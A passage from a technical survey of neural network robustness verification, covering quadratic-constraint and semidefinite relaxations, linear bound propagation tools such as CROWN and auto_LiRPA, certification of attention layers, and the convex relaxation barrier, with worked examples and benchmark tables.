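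The equation z(z − y) = 0 holds only for ReLU. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) replaces it with quadratic inequalities that other activation functions satisfy, using a technique from control theory. The method removes the activation function from the network and keeps only these inequalities, so anything proved about the looser system also holds for the network.

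The most general inequality uses the activation's slope. If every chord of the curve h has a slope between α and β, then any two inputs y and y′ with outputs z and z′ satisfy

> (z − z′ − α(y − y′))·(z − z′ − β(y − y′)) ≤ 0.

For ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, α = 0 and β = 1 are valid. For leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number a, α = a and β = 1. Pre-activation bounds tighten the constraint. For example, if the input y to tanh lies in [−1, 2], the output z lies between 0.482y and y, so (z − 0.482y)(z − y) ≤ 0. A verifier can also combine several such constraints, each centered on a different point of the curve.

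The slope inequality can also link two different neurons anywhere in the network, as long as both use the same activation function. In the two-neuron example, this does not lower the bound, because the SDP's optimal vectors already satisfy the inequality. This agrees with Fazlyab and colleagues' finding that such pairs gave no visible gain within a layer but tightened the bounds considerably when they linked neurons in different layers.

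The S-procedure turns the inequalities into a certificate. Each known inequality takes the form vᵀQv ≥ 0, where v stacks the inputs, the hidden outputs and the constant 1, and the desired conclusion takes the form vᵀSv ≤ 0. An SDP then searches for weights on the known inequalities, non-negative wherever an inequality requires it, such that the weighted sum of the matrices Q plus S has no positive eigenvalue. For any real input, the weighted sum contributes a non-negative amount and the total is at most zero, so vᵀSv must be at most zero. Any weights that meet the condition therefore prove the conclusion.

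The comparison used random ReLU networks with ten inputs and one output, in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2. For each depth, the table gives the average upper bound on the output over 100 networks, and lower is better. Mixed-integer programming, an exact method, produced results only for the two smallest depths.

| Hidden layers | Exact | Quadratic constraints | SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
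| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 |

Both SDP bounds are within 6% of the exact value with one hidden layer, but 24% and 34% above it with two. They loosen with depth, as expected from Zhang's analysis. The LP bound loosens much faster, from 1.6 times the bound of Raghunathan and colleagues' SDP with one layer to 11 times with five. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) likewise describes the SDP's relative advantage over LP methods as growing with depth. The pairwise constraints between neurons add a smaller gain, reaching 18% at five layers.

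These networks are tiny and have random weights, and all the experiments used ReLU. The framework covers sigmoid and tanh in theory, but Fazlyab and colleagues did not measure how tight its bounds are for them. They expect the bounds to be looser there, since ReLU lies exactly on the edge of its wedge and the smooth functions do not.

### What an interior-point solver costs

General-purpose SDP solvers such as MOSEK and SeDuMi use interior-point methods, which solve a large system of linear equations at each step. The matrix P has one row for the constant, one for each input and one for each hidden neuron. For the largest network that Raghunathan and colleagues certified, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, P has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries. The LP for the same network has roughly one variable per neuron. On a 4-core processor, MOSEK took about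 25 minutes per example for the SDP and about 5 minutes for the LP. Zhang reports 5 to 20 minutes for a network with only three layers of 50 neurons, on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels.

Each step factorises matrices with as many rows as P, and the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of rows. The number of constraints also grows with the number of neurons, and solving for their multipliers takes time cubic in the number of constraints. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) gives this cubic growth as the reason SDP verifiers handle only small models. The CIFAR-10 network of 6,244 ReLUs on which De Palma and colleagues compared dual methods would need a matrix with 9,317 rows, about eight times as many. With cubic scaling, an example that took 25 minutes at the smaller size would take more than nine days, if the matrices fit in memory at all.

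The pairwise slope constraints add to this because n neurons form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Fazlyab and colleagues consider including all of them infeasible even for medium-sized networks, but they found that most pairs do not tighten the bound. They left open how to identify the useful pairs in advance.

As with the LP, a solver stopped early gives a proof only if it returns feasible dual multipliers. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) replaces the interior-point solver with a method that needs far less memory.

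## Which layers and activation functions each method can handle

The derivations so far assume a chain of fully connected layers with an activation function after each one. Most networks in use also contain convolutions, pooling, skip connections, gates or attention, and a certifier has to bound all of them.

Saying that a method supports a layer can mean that its mathematics covers the layer, that its original paper tested the layer, or that current software runs it. Often only some of these are true. Fast-Lin's recursion applies to convolutions unchanged, but Weng and colleagues tested only fully connected networks and left convolutional ones to later work. Software built on the same recursion now handles both kinds of network.

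### The 2018 comparison and an updated one

The CROWN paper by Zhang and colleagues compared methods by four properties: a non-trivial bound, support for more than one hidden layer, scalability, and support for activation functions other than ReLU. Only CROWN had all four in that comparison, but several of the entries need correcting.

Their table lists the gradient-based SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues as having only one of the compared properties, a non-trivial bound. The same group's second relaxation removed the limit on depth within the year. Listing the first method as ReLU-only was too strict even in 2018, because its derivation requires only that the activation's slope lie between 0 and 1, which is also true of the sigmoid and tanh.

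The table marks the exact solvers, Reluplex and Ehlers's Planet, as unscalable. That is still fair for those two programs, but De Palma and colleagues have since run complete branch and bound on networks with more than 6,000 ReLUs, about twenty times as many as in the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified. The table omits the Lagrangian dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues describe in one sentence as handling general activations but trading bound quality against scalability. Later measurements support this description, since the dual's bounds become tighter than CROWN's only after many more passes.

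CROWN's own entry, "general", refers to activation functions. It says nothing about layers, and all the test networks were fully connected.

The table below updates the comparison and adds layer types. "Tested" means the original paper tested the method on that type of layer, and "later" means other papers or software have since done so. "Possible" means the mathematics covers the layer but none of the work discussed here tested it. "No" means the method would need a new derivation. The last row covers auto_LiRPA, a library for applying linear bound propagation to any network structure, introduced by Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*.

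| Method | Hidden layers | Convolution | Residual connections | Batch normalisation | Average / max pooling | Sigmoid, tanh | Recurrent cells | Softmax, attention | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based SDP | one | possible | possible | possible | possible / no | possible | no | no | ℓ∞ |
| Multi-layer SDP | any number | later | possible | possible | possible / possible | possible | possible | later, single heads | ℓ∞, ℓ2 |
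| Wong-Kolter dual | any number | tested | later | possible | possible / possible | no | ReLU cells only | no | any ℓp ball |
| Lagrangian dual | any number | later | possible | possible | possible / possible | tested | possible | products only | any set over which a linear function is easy to minimise |
| Fast-Lin | any number | later | later | possible | possible / possible | no | ReLU cells only | no | any ℓp ball |
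| CROWN | any number | later | later | later | later / later | tested | later | later | any ℓp ball |
| auto_LiRPA | any number | tested | tested | tested | later / later | tested | tested | tested | ℓp balls, word substitutions |

### Layers that are weighted sums

A convolution slides a small filter over an image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. Each output is a linear function of the input, so the layer can be written as an ordinary weight matrix W in which most entries are zero and the others repeat. A layer of sixteen 4 × 4 filters that turns a 28 × 28 image into sixteen 14 × 14 maps has 256 weights, not counting biases. Its W has 784 × 3,136 entries, about 2.5 million.

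The dual and linear methods need only products with W or its transpose, which can be computed by sliding the filter. An interior-point SDP solver needs each constraint's coefficients listed explicitly, so a verifier has to unroll the convolution first. Nearly all entries of W are zero, so unrolling is less of a problem than the size of the matrix P. Convolutional layers have many neurons, and for this single layer P would have 3,921 rows, more than three times as many as for any network that Raghunathan and colleagues certified.

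Average pooling is also a weighted sum. So is batch normalisation after training, when it shifts and rescales each feature by a stored mean and standard deviation, so a verifier can merge this step into the layer before it. Layer normalisation, which Transformers use, is not linear because it divides each word's vector by that vector's own standard deviation, so an attacker who changes the word also changes the divisor.

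### Skip connections

A residual network adds a block's input to its output, so the next layer receives x + F(x). The backward pass applies the weights on that sum directly to x and also propagates them back through F, which gives a second set of weights on x. Because both sets multiply the same x, the method adds them before finding the worst point in the ball.

Adding first matters. Let f(x) = x − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 3. The true minimum is −1. Since the ReLU has a negative weight, it takes its upper line, 0.75(x + 1), and the two branches together give

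> f(x) ≥ x − 0.75x − 0.75 = 0.25x − 0.75 ≥ −1,

which is exact. Bounding the branches separately gives −1 for the first and −3 for the second, or −4 in total.

In the dual network, ν̂ at a layer is likewise the sum of the terms from every layer that takes its output as input. In the SDP, a skip connection only changes which entries of P appear in a linear constraint. For the gradient-based SDP, a skip connection past the single hidden layer adds a constant to the gradient.

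### Max-pooling and newer activation functions

Max-pooling returns the largest of several inputs x₁, …, xₙ, where each xᵢ has bounds lᵢ and uᵢ. If one input's lower bound is above every other input's upper bound, the layer always returns that input and, like a stable neuron, needs no relaxation. Otherwise, any single input is a valid linear lower bound, because the maximum is at least as large as every input.

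For an upper bound, pick a number m that is at least as large as every lᵢ. The maximum cannot exceed m plus the sum of the amounts by which inputs exceed m, which are ReLU(xᵢ − m). Replacing each of these ReLUs by the top side of its triangle gives

> max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ m + Σ (uᵢ − m)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ), over the inputs with uᵢ > m.

With two inputs between 0 and 1, m = 0 gives the bound x₁ + x₂, m = 1 gives the constant 1, and m = 1/2 gives (1 + x₁ + x₂)/2. The first is exact when both inputs are 0 and the second when both are 1. No linear function is exact at both points and valid everywhere. It would have to equal 1/2 at the centre of the square, which is midway between those two points. But the centre is also midway between the other two corners, where the function must be at least 1, so its value there would have to be at least 1 as well.

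A method that supports only ReLU can still bound max-pooling, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), and n − 1 such steps find the maximum of n inputs. For two inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation of this formula again gives the m = 1/2 bound. These steps add depth, so the gradient-based SDP cannot use them for pooling after a hidden layer, which would amount to a second hidden layer.

Linear bound propagation can handle activation functions that became popular after 2018 without new theory, given two valid lines over the range [l, u], one above the function and one below. GELU multiplies y by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below y. It dips to about −0.17 near y = −0.75 before it rises, so the tightest lines on the falling part slope downwards. Zhang and colleagues state the CROWN theorem for non-negative slopes only to simplify the exposition, and note that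 it extends to negative ones. Valid lines also exist for functions with jumps, such as rounding down, which always gives a value between y − 1 and y.

Many verifiers now support functions besides ReLU. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reproduce the developers' own descriptions of their tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The developers of α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier that grew out of CROWN, list sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions and both kinds of pooling. Those of PyRAT, which propagates a type of polytope called a zonotope instead of pairs of lines, list softmax and rounding down. Bright uses the same family of bounds as α,β-CROWN but currently supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. The difference is in what each team has implemented, since the same mathematics is available to both.

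### Products of two perturbed quantities

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and passes a state from each step to the next. Unrolling it over a fixed number of steps gives a deep feed-forward network that reuses the same weights in every layer, so a plain ReLU cell needs no new technique. An LSTM, a widely used recurrent cell, also multiplies its state by gates, which are sigmoid outputs between 0 and 1. The attacker can influence both the state and the gates.

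Attention, the central operation of a Transformer, multiplies perturbed quantities twice. The network computes three vectors for each token (a word, part of a word or a patch of an image): a query, a key and a value. An attention head takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, which gives a score sⱼ for each token j. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

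> softmaxⱼ(s) = exp(sⱼ)/Σᵣ exp(sᵣ),

and the head outputs the average of the values with these weights. A perturbed word changes its query, key and value together.

Two lines cannot bound a product, because xy depends on two variables. The method needs planes instead. Suppose x lies between l and u, and y lies between l′ and u′. Then x − l, u − x, y − l′ and u′ − y are all non-negative, and so are their products. Multiplying out (x − l)(y − l′) ≥ 0 and (u − x)(u′ − y) ≥ 0 gives two lower planes:

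> xy ≥ l′x + ly − ll′,
>
> xy ≥ u′x + uy − uu′.

The mixed products (x − l)(u′ − y) and (u − x)(y − l′) give two upper planes:

> xy ≤ u′x + ly − lu′,
>
> xy ≤ l′x + uy − ul′.

For x in [0, 2] and y in [1, 3], the lower planes are x and 3x + 2y − 6, and the upper planes are 3x and x + 2y − 2. At the centre, (1, 2), the product xy is 2, both lower planes give 1 and both upper planes give 3. The first lower plane lies (x − l)(y − l′) below xy, so it is exact along two edges of the box, too low by a quarter of the box's area at the centre, and too low by the full area at the opposite corner.

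The backward recursion then works as before. It replaces each product with a lower plane if the product's weight is positive and an upper plane if it is negative, then passes the coefficients to x and y. The errors add up across products, and each attention score in OpenAI's language model GPT-2 small is a sum of 64 products.

For a product, the Lagrangian dual instead minimises ν₁x + ν₂y − λxy over the box. The expression is linear in each variable separately, so its minimum lies at one of the four corners. With the best multipliers, the dual is as tight as all four planes together.

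An SDP has an entry of P for every product, so it can write the equation z = xy exactly and is loose only because it drops the rank condition. The benefit appears when several products share factors. Take x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, all between −1 and 1, and bound

> x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ − x₂y₂ = x₁(y₁ + y₂) + x₂(y₁ − y₂).

The true maximum is 2, because |y₁ + y₂| + |y₁ − y₂| cannot exceed 2. The planes give 4, because when all four variables are zero they still allow each product to be anywhere from −1 to 1. In the SDP the variables become vectors of length at most 1, and the parallelogram law limits ‖Y₁ + Y₂‖ + ‖Y₁ − Y₂‖ to 2√2, or about 2.83. Ataei (2026) recalls in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that, for sums of products like this one over boxes centred on zero, the SDP value is at most the Grothendieck constant (below 1.79) times the true maximum, however many variables there are.

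### From one architecture at a time to any graph

Researchers gradually extended the linear methods to more architectures. In 2018, Wong, Schmidt, Metzen and Kolter extended the Wong-Kolter dual to networks with skip connections. In 2019, CNN-Cert, by Boopathy and colleagues, gave explicit linear bounds for convolutions, residual blocks, batch normalisation and max-pooling. POPQORN, by Ko and colleagues, extended CROWN to recurrent networks the same year, and Shi and colleagues extended CROWN to Transformers in 2020.

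Each of these projects came with its own code, a situation Xu and colleagues compare to the years before automatic differentiation, when researchers had to program the gradients of each new network by hand. According to their survey, the released code for Fast-Lin and CROWN handled only fully connected networks on CPUs, and the Wong-Kolter code also supported ResNets but still required ReLUs.

Their library removes the need for a new derivation by treating a network as a computational graph. Each node is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and arrows connect it to the nodes whose values it uses. The backward pass works on any graph without cycles:

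1. Give the output node a weight of 1 (an identity matrix if there are several outputs) and every other node a weight of 0.
2. Choose a node for which all the nodes that use its value are finished.
3. Apply the rule for that operation, which replaces the node's value with a linear bound in terms of its inputs.
4. Add the resulting weights to any weights that those inputs already have, and reset the node's own weight to zero.
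5. Repeat until only the network's inputs carry weights, then find the worst case over the perturbation set.

The addition in step 4 is the rule for skip connections, including those in a DenseNet, where a layer's output feeds many later layers. Most operations are weighted sums, functions of one variable, or functions of two variables, and each type has one general rule. A new architecture needs no new rules unless it uses a new activation function, which needs a pair of bounding lines.

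Xu and colleagues also describe a forward version, which passes a lower and an upper linear function of the input from node to node. Its running time grows with the number of perturbed inputs, while the time for one backward pass grows with the number of outputs. For their example network with two inputs and two hidden layers, interval arithmetic bounds the output between −56 and 32, the forward version between −56 and 24.3, and the backward version between −42 and 24.3.

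The last step works for any set over which a linear function is easy to minimise, including sets of sentences. Suppose an attacker may replace up to δ words of a sentence with listed synonyms, and the backward pass has produced a weight vector aᵢ for the numerical representation e(wᵢ) of each word wᵢ. Let g(i, j) be the lowest value over the first i words with j of them replaced. Then

> g(i, j) = min{ g(i − 1, j) + aᵢ·e(wᵢ), g(i − 1, j − 1) + min over synonyms w of aᵢ·e(w) }.

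Replacing exactly six words in a 20-word sentence, with eight synonyms available for each word, gives about ten billion variants. The recursion finds the worst variant for the linear bound using at most 140 table entries.

Xu and colleagues tested the library on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. For a Transformer with ordinary training and 82.0% accuracy, it certified 65.0% of test sentences against one replaced word and 38.7% against up to six. For an LSTM with ordinary training and 84.9% accuracy, the same bounds certified none. The LSTM's many gated steps may explain the difference, but the experiment does not show whether the bounds were loose or the network was fragile. When Xu and colleagues trained both networks to be certifiable, each reached about 77% verified accuracy against six replacements.

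In the image experiments, the larger architectures that the method supports did not always have lower verified error. All the networks had certified training. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, a plain seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation had a verified error of 66.6%. DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt, which are larger and usually more accurate, had verified errors of 67.6% to 68.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes and perturbations of 1/255, WideResNet had a lower verified error than the plain network, 84.1% compared with 87.3%.

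Support for general graphs also made certified training more practical with many classes. A certificate for K classes needs a bound on each margin, which makes training slow when K is large. Xu and colleagues instead added the training loss to the graph as a final node and bounded that single number, a technique they call loss fusion. They used it to train on 1,000-class ImageNet with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The verified error at 1/255 was 91.3%, so the method certified only 8.7% of test images.

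### Tighter bounds for attention

Once verification software could handle Transformers, research turned to how loose the bounds were. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, began with the choice of planes. The verifier of Shi and colleagues always used the first lower plane and the first upper plane given above. Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower plane, and the same holds for the upper planes.

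The larger of two planes L₁ and L₂ can be written as L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁). Replacing this ReLU by its lower line, with a slope α between 0 and 1, gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂, so choosing the plane is the same problem as choosing CROWN's lower slope. Liu and colleagues tried two solutions from the ReLU literature, CROWN's smallest-area rule and gradient-based optimisation of every α for the final margin, as in α-CROWN.

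Unlike optimisation, the area rule gives no reason to choose one extreme slope over the other here unless the verifier has tighter bounds on L₂ − L₁ than the box provides. Over the box, L₂ − L₁ always ranges from minus the box's area to plus the box's area, so both slopes leave the same area.

The tests covered ten sentiment classifiers, which were Transformers with one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. In each of 1,400 tasks, the attacker could move one word's vector within an ℓ1 ball, and the verifiers searched for the largest certifiable radius. The new planes made little difference with one layer, but with six layers the optimised planes certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the older planes from Shi and colleagues did, and the area rule certified radii up to 1.8 times as large. The area rule did worse than the older planes on a few tasks, and optimisation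 did worse on one. All the networks except TinyBERT used a normalisation layer that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which removes one of the harder operations.

Earlier verifiers also relaxed softmax loosely, bounding the function first and then combining the result with the rest of the network. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) instead minimises the combination that the network uses, Σ cⱼ·exp(sⱼ)/Σ exp(sⱼ), given a coefficient cⱼ for each attention weight and an interval for each score sⱼ.

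If all scores but one are fixed, this ratio either only rises or only falls as the remaining score grows, so it is smallest when every score is at an end of its interval. That leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K tokens, but only K + 1 need checking. Putting more weight on small coefficients lowers the ratio, so once the tokens are sorted by coefficient, those before some cut-off take their upper ends and the rest take their lower ends. With coefficients 0, 1 and 2, and with exp(sⱼ) between 1 and 2 for each token, the four candidates are 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 1, so the exact minimum is 3/4. Bounding each weight separately, between 0.2 and 0.5, gives a looser lower bound of 0.6.

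Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no method that uses only the coefficients and the score intervals can give a tighter bound. Their problem is the softmax layer's problem in the Lagrangian dual, with the multipliers on the scores set to zero. This removes the link between the scores and the input, which a tighter bound has to restore.

They tested small attention networks on MNIST images cut into patches. On the task of telling 0 from 1, with 16 patches and ε = 0.03, the exact softmax step raised the share of correctly classified images that could be certified from 20.3% with CROWN to 77.8%. With all ten digits at ε = 0.02, the share rose from 3.3% to 12.9%, which left most images undecided.

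Researchers disagree about why Transformers remain harder to verify. Rezazadeh and Davoodi attribute this to softmax attention, while Ataei argues that the obstacle is the product of query and key. He shows how to compute a head's exact worst case, including softmax, in polynomial time when the query is fixed and the keys vary in boxes or ellipsoids. If the query can vary too, the problem is NP-hard over boxes, even with two tokens. The ten-digit results fit his view, since an exact softmax bound did not settle most cases there. However, some of those images may not be robust, and the verifier also bounded the values separately from the scores.

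Ataei's own certificate combines a matrix of products, like P in the SDP, with a constraint that represents one side of the exponential exactly and a chord that bounds the other. For small perturbations, its error shrinks roughly with the square of the radius, while the error of interval bounds shrinks only in proportion to the radius. Ataei attributes the looseness of CROWN-style bounds on attention to the way they handle one operation at a time. They add up the worst second-order error of each operation, although no single input may cause all of these errors at once.

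On all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, his certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. It bounds one head's contribution in one chosen direction, with perturbations applied after layer normalisation. It does not certify the model's next-word prediction, which would require bounding the perturbation's effect through all twelve blocks.

The deepest Transformers in these studies for which a verifier bounded the whole network's output are the six-layer classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested, with only one word allowed to change. The 2026 competition's image benchmarks, described by Ladner and colleagues, include VGG16, a convolutional network with 138 million parameters and max-pooling, and vision Transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Another benchmark has generative networks of up to 68 million parameters, some with Transformer blocks,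 but only five input numbers can vary. Layer support no longer keeps tools from entering such benchmarks. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool by Kaulen that searches for a counterexample and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN through auto_LiRPA, took part in all of them.

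## The shared limit of the linear methods and how later verifiers pass it

On the two-neuron network, the dual methods, Fast-Lin and the LP relaxation all give 3ε. They agree because Fast-Lin and the Wong-Kolter dual network perform the same computation, and no method of this kind can give a tighter bound than the LP relaxation.

### One computation with two derivations

In the fixed-slope dual network, each ReLU in layer k multiplies the backward signal by 1, 0 or u/(u − l). Let D⁽ᵏ⁾ be the diagonal matrix of these factors. Wong and Kolter define this matrix for their layer-by-layer algorithm, and Weng and colleagues define the same one for Fast-Lin. Let a⁽ᵏ⁾ be Fast-Lin's weights on the pre-activation values of layer k, and â⁽ᵏ⁾ its weights on the layer's outputs. The two methods' lower bounds on a margin then match term by term.

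| Part of the computation | Dual network | Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the output | ν⁽ᴸ⁾ = −c | a⁽ᴸ⁾ = c |
| Back through the weights | ν̂⁽ᵏ⁾ = (W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾)ᵀν⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ | â⁽ᵏ⁾ = a⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ |
| Back through the ReLUs | ν⁽ᵏ⁾ = D⁽ᵏ⁾ν̂⁽ᵏ⁾ | a⁽ᵏ⁾ = â⁽ᵏ⁾D⁽ᵏ⁾ |
| Contribution of the biases | −Σ ν⁽ᵏ⁾·b⁽ᵏ⁾ | Σ a⁽ᵏ⁾·b⁽ᵏ⁾ |
| Contribution of the input | −ν̂⁽⁰⁾·x̄ − ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁ | â⁽⁰⁾·x̄ − ε‖â⁽⁰⁾‖₁ |
| Contribution of the unstable neurons | Σ lⱼ·max(νⱼ, 0) | −Σ aⱼlⱼ, over neurons with aⱼ < 0 |

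The columns differ only by a transpose and a change of sign, with a⁽ᵏ⁾ = −ν⁽ᵏ⁾. In the last row, when νⱼ is positive, aⱼ is negative, so Fast-Lin uses the upper line and includes its constant.

The match also holds for other slopes, including those CROWN uses. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives a dual pass for any pair of lines that bound an activation from above and below. At each neuron, the pass multiplies ν̂ by the slope of the upper line if ν̂ is positive and by the slope of the lower line if it is negative.

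Several verifiers that different groups published in 2018 and 2019 are nearly the same. Salman and colleagues point out that DeepZ and Neurify use the same ReLU relaxation as Fast-Lin and produce the same bounds, and that DeepPoly matches CROWN in both respects. Among other differences, DeepZ and DeepPoly account for floating-point rounding, and Neurify adds a branch-and-bound search.

### The layer-wise barrier

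Salman and colleagues place all these methods in one framework. It replaces each activation equation z = h(y) with

> h₋(y) ≤ z ≤ h₊(y) for y between l and u,

where h₋ is a convex function below h and h₊ is a concave function above it. CROWN uses one straight line for each, and interval arithmetic uses two horizontal lines. The tightest choice takes the greatest convex function below h and the smallest concave function above it. For a ReLU this gives the triangle, so the best value in the framework is the LP's. For tanh it gives a region whose boundary consists of two straight segments and parts of the curve itself.

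Two theorems show that using the dual problem does not avoid this limit. The dual of the relaxed problem has the same optimum as the relaxed problem, provided that h₋ and h₊ have bounded slopes. The dual of the original, non-convex problem also has that optimum. Dvijotham and colleagues proved this for ReLU, and Salman and colleagues extended it to sigmoid, tanh, step functions, polynomials and max-pooling over windows that do not overlap. Their result requires that no two outputs of the activation layer share an input. Softmax does not meet this condition because every attention weight depends on every score.

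The limit depends on l and u, so the strongest version is the full LP, which also computes those bounds by linear programming.

### What 22 CPU-years of linear programs gained

Salman and colleagues solved this full LP on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to measure how much looser the faster methods' bounds are. Checking ten images on a network of 10,000 neurons takes roughly 100,000 LPs, which would occupy one machine for about 11 days at ten seconds each. They used a cluster of 1,000 nodes, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

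They compared the full LP with Wong and Kolter's fixed-slope dual, PGD attacks, and a mixed-integer solver, which is exact if it finishes. The table shows error rates on the MNIST test set for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The true error under attack lies within the mixed-integer range, whose ends differ where the solver reached its one-hour limit.

| Training and ℓ∞ radius | Error found by PGD | Mixed-integer range | Certified error, full LP | Certified error, fixed-slope dual |
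|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Wong-Kolter, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Wong-Kolter, 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the seven combinations of network and radius without certified training, the full LP closed between 3% and 36% of the gap between the dual's certified error and the error PGD found. A weak attack cannot explain the remaining gap. For the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, the true error is at most 34.37%, so at least 27 points of the LP's 61.59% certified error come from the relaxation.

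A second experiment measured certified ℓ∞ radii on ten images per network. For a small convolutional MNIST network with adversarial training, the average radius was 0.073 with the fixed-slope dual, 0.077 when only the last step used an exact LP, and 0.086 with the full LP. PGD found adversarial examples at an average radius of 0.155. Across all the MNIST networks without certified training, the median ratio of PGD's radius to the full LP's ranged from about 1.5 to 5. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from about 1.3 to 2.1. The sample was small, and the search for the LP radii stopped within 5% of the dual's radius, so small differences between the methods mean little. The large gap between the LP and PGD radii appeared on both datasets and at every network size.

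Salman and colleagues conclude that solving the same relaxation faster or better will not make certificates tight on such networks. This barrier applies to methods that relax each activation separately over an interval for its input. It does not apply to semidefinite relaxations, bounds on the gradient, exact solvers, or relaxations that treat a ReLU together with the weighted sum before it.

### Optimising the slopes for every layer

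The linear methods can't give tighter bounds than the full LP, but a verifier can approach those bounds without an LP solver. With l and u fixed, the best slopes α for the output bound give the LP value for those l and u, which corresponds to solving only the last step exactly in the experiments above. But l and u come from backward passes with their own slopes, and α-CROWN treats all these slopes as variables. According to its developers' description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, it uses gradient ascent to optimise the hidden-layer and final bounds jointly. As with the dual methods, the verifier can stop after any step and still have a proven bound.

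Joint optimisation can beat an LP that keeps its pre-activation bounds fixed. Take the two-neuron network with ε = 1 and add a second hidden layer with one neuron,

> y₃ = z₁ + z₂ + 0.5, z₃ = ReLU(y₃).

Suppose the rival's lead is z₃ − z₁ − z₂ − 0.6, with z₁ and z₂ reaching the final layer through skip connections. Since z₁ + z₂ is never negative, the third neuron is always on and z₃ − z₁ − z₂ is always 0.5. The rival's lead is therefore always −0.1, so the prediction is safe.

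With Fast-Lin's slopes, the bounds on y₃ are −0.5 and 3.5, so the method treats the third neuron as unstable. The triangle relaxation then allows z₃ to be as large as 0.875·(y₃ + 0.5). At x = 0, with z₁ = z₂ = 0 and y₃ = 0.5, z₃ can reach 0.875 in the LP, so the LP cannot certify the input. Better multipliers for the output bound do not help, because they do not change the triangle. Lowering the slopes of the first two neurons from 1/2 to 0 raises the lower bound on y₃ to 0.5. The third neuron is then stable, and the method gives exactly 0.5.

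The full LP also finds this bound on y₃. Narrower intervals produce triangles that lie inside those from wider intervals, so α-CROWN cannot give a tighter bound than the full LP on the same relaxation. α-CROWN's advantage is that it runs backward passes on a GPU instead of solving a separate LP for each neuron.

### Several inputs to one neuron

The triangle describes how a neuron's output depends on a single number, its input y. Different inputs x can give the same y, and the triangle treats them alike. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) remove y and relax the output directly in terms of the neuron's separate inputs x.

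Let y = w·x + b, with each xᵢ in a known interval. Call the end of the interval that makes y smaller the low end of xᵢ, and the other the high end. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of y when the inputs in I are at their low ends and all the others are at their high ends. Choose I and one more input h such that ℓ(I) is at least 0 but becomes negative when h also moves to its low end. Then

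> z ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − lowᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(xₕ − lowₕ)/(highₕ − lowₕ), with the sum over i in I.

These upper bounds, together with z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and the intervals, describe the smallest convex region containing the neuron's true behaviour over the input box.

For z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) in the two-neuron network, there are two such bounds:

> z₁ ≤ x₁ + ε and z₁ ≤ x₂ + ε.

The triangle's upper side, z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε, is their average and therefore weaker than the pair. For z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the bounds are z₂ ≤ x₁ + ε and z₂ ≤ ε − x₂. Adding the second bound for each neuron gives

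> z₁ + z₂ ≤ (x₂ + ε) + (ε − x₂) = 2ε,

the exact maximum, which neither the LP nor the semidefinite relaxation reaches.

The advantage over the triangle can grow with the number of inputs. Let z = ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ), with n even and every input between −1 and 1. If half the inputs are 1 and the other half are −1, the true output is 0. The triangle allows z to be as large as n/2, but the inequality whose set I consists of the inputs at −1 limits z to 0.

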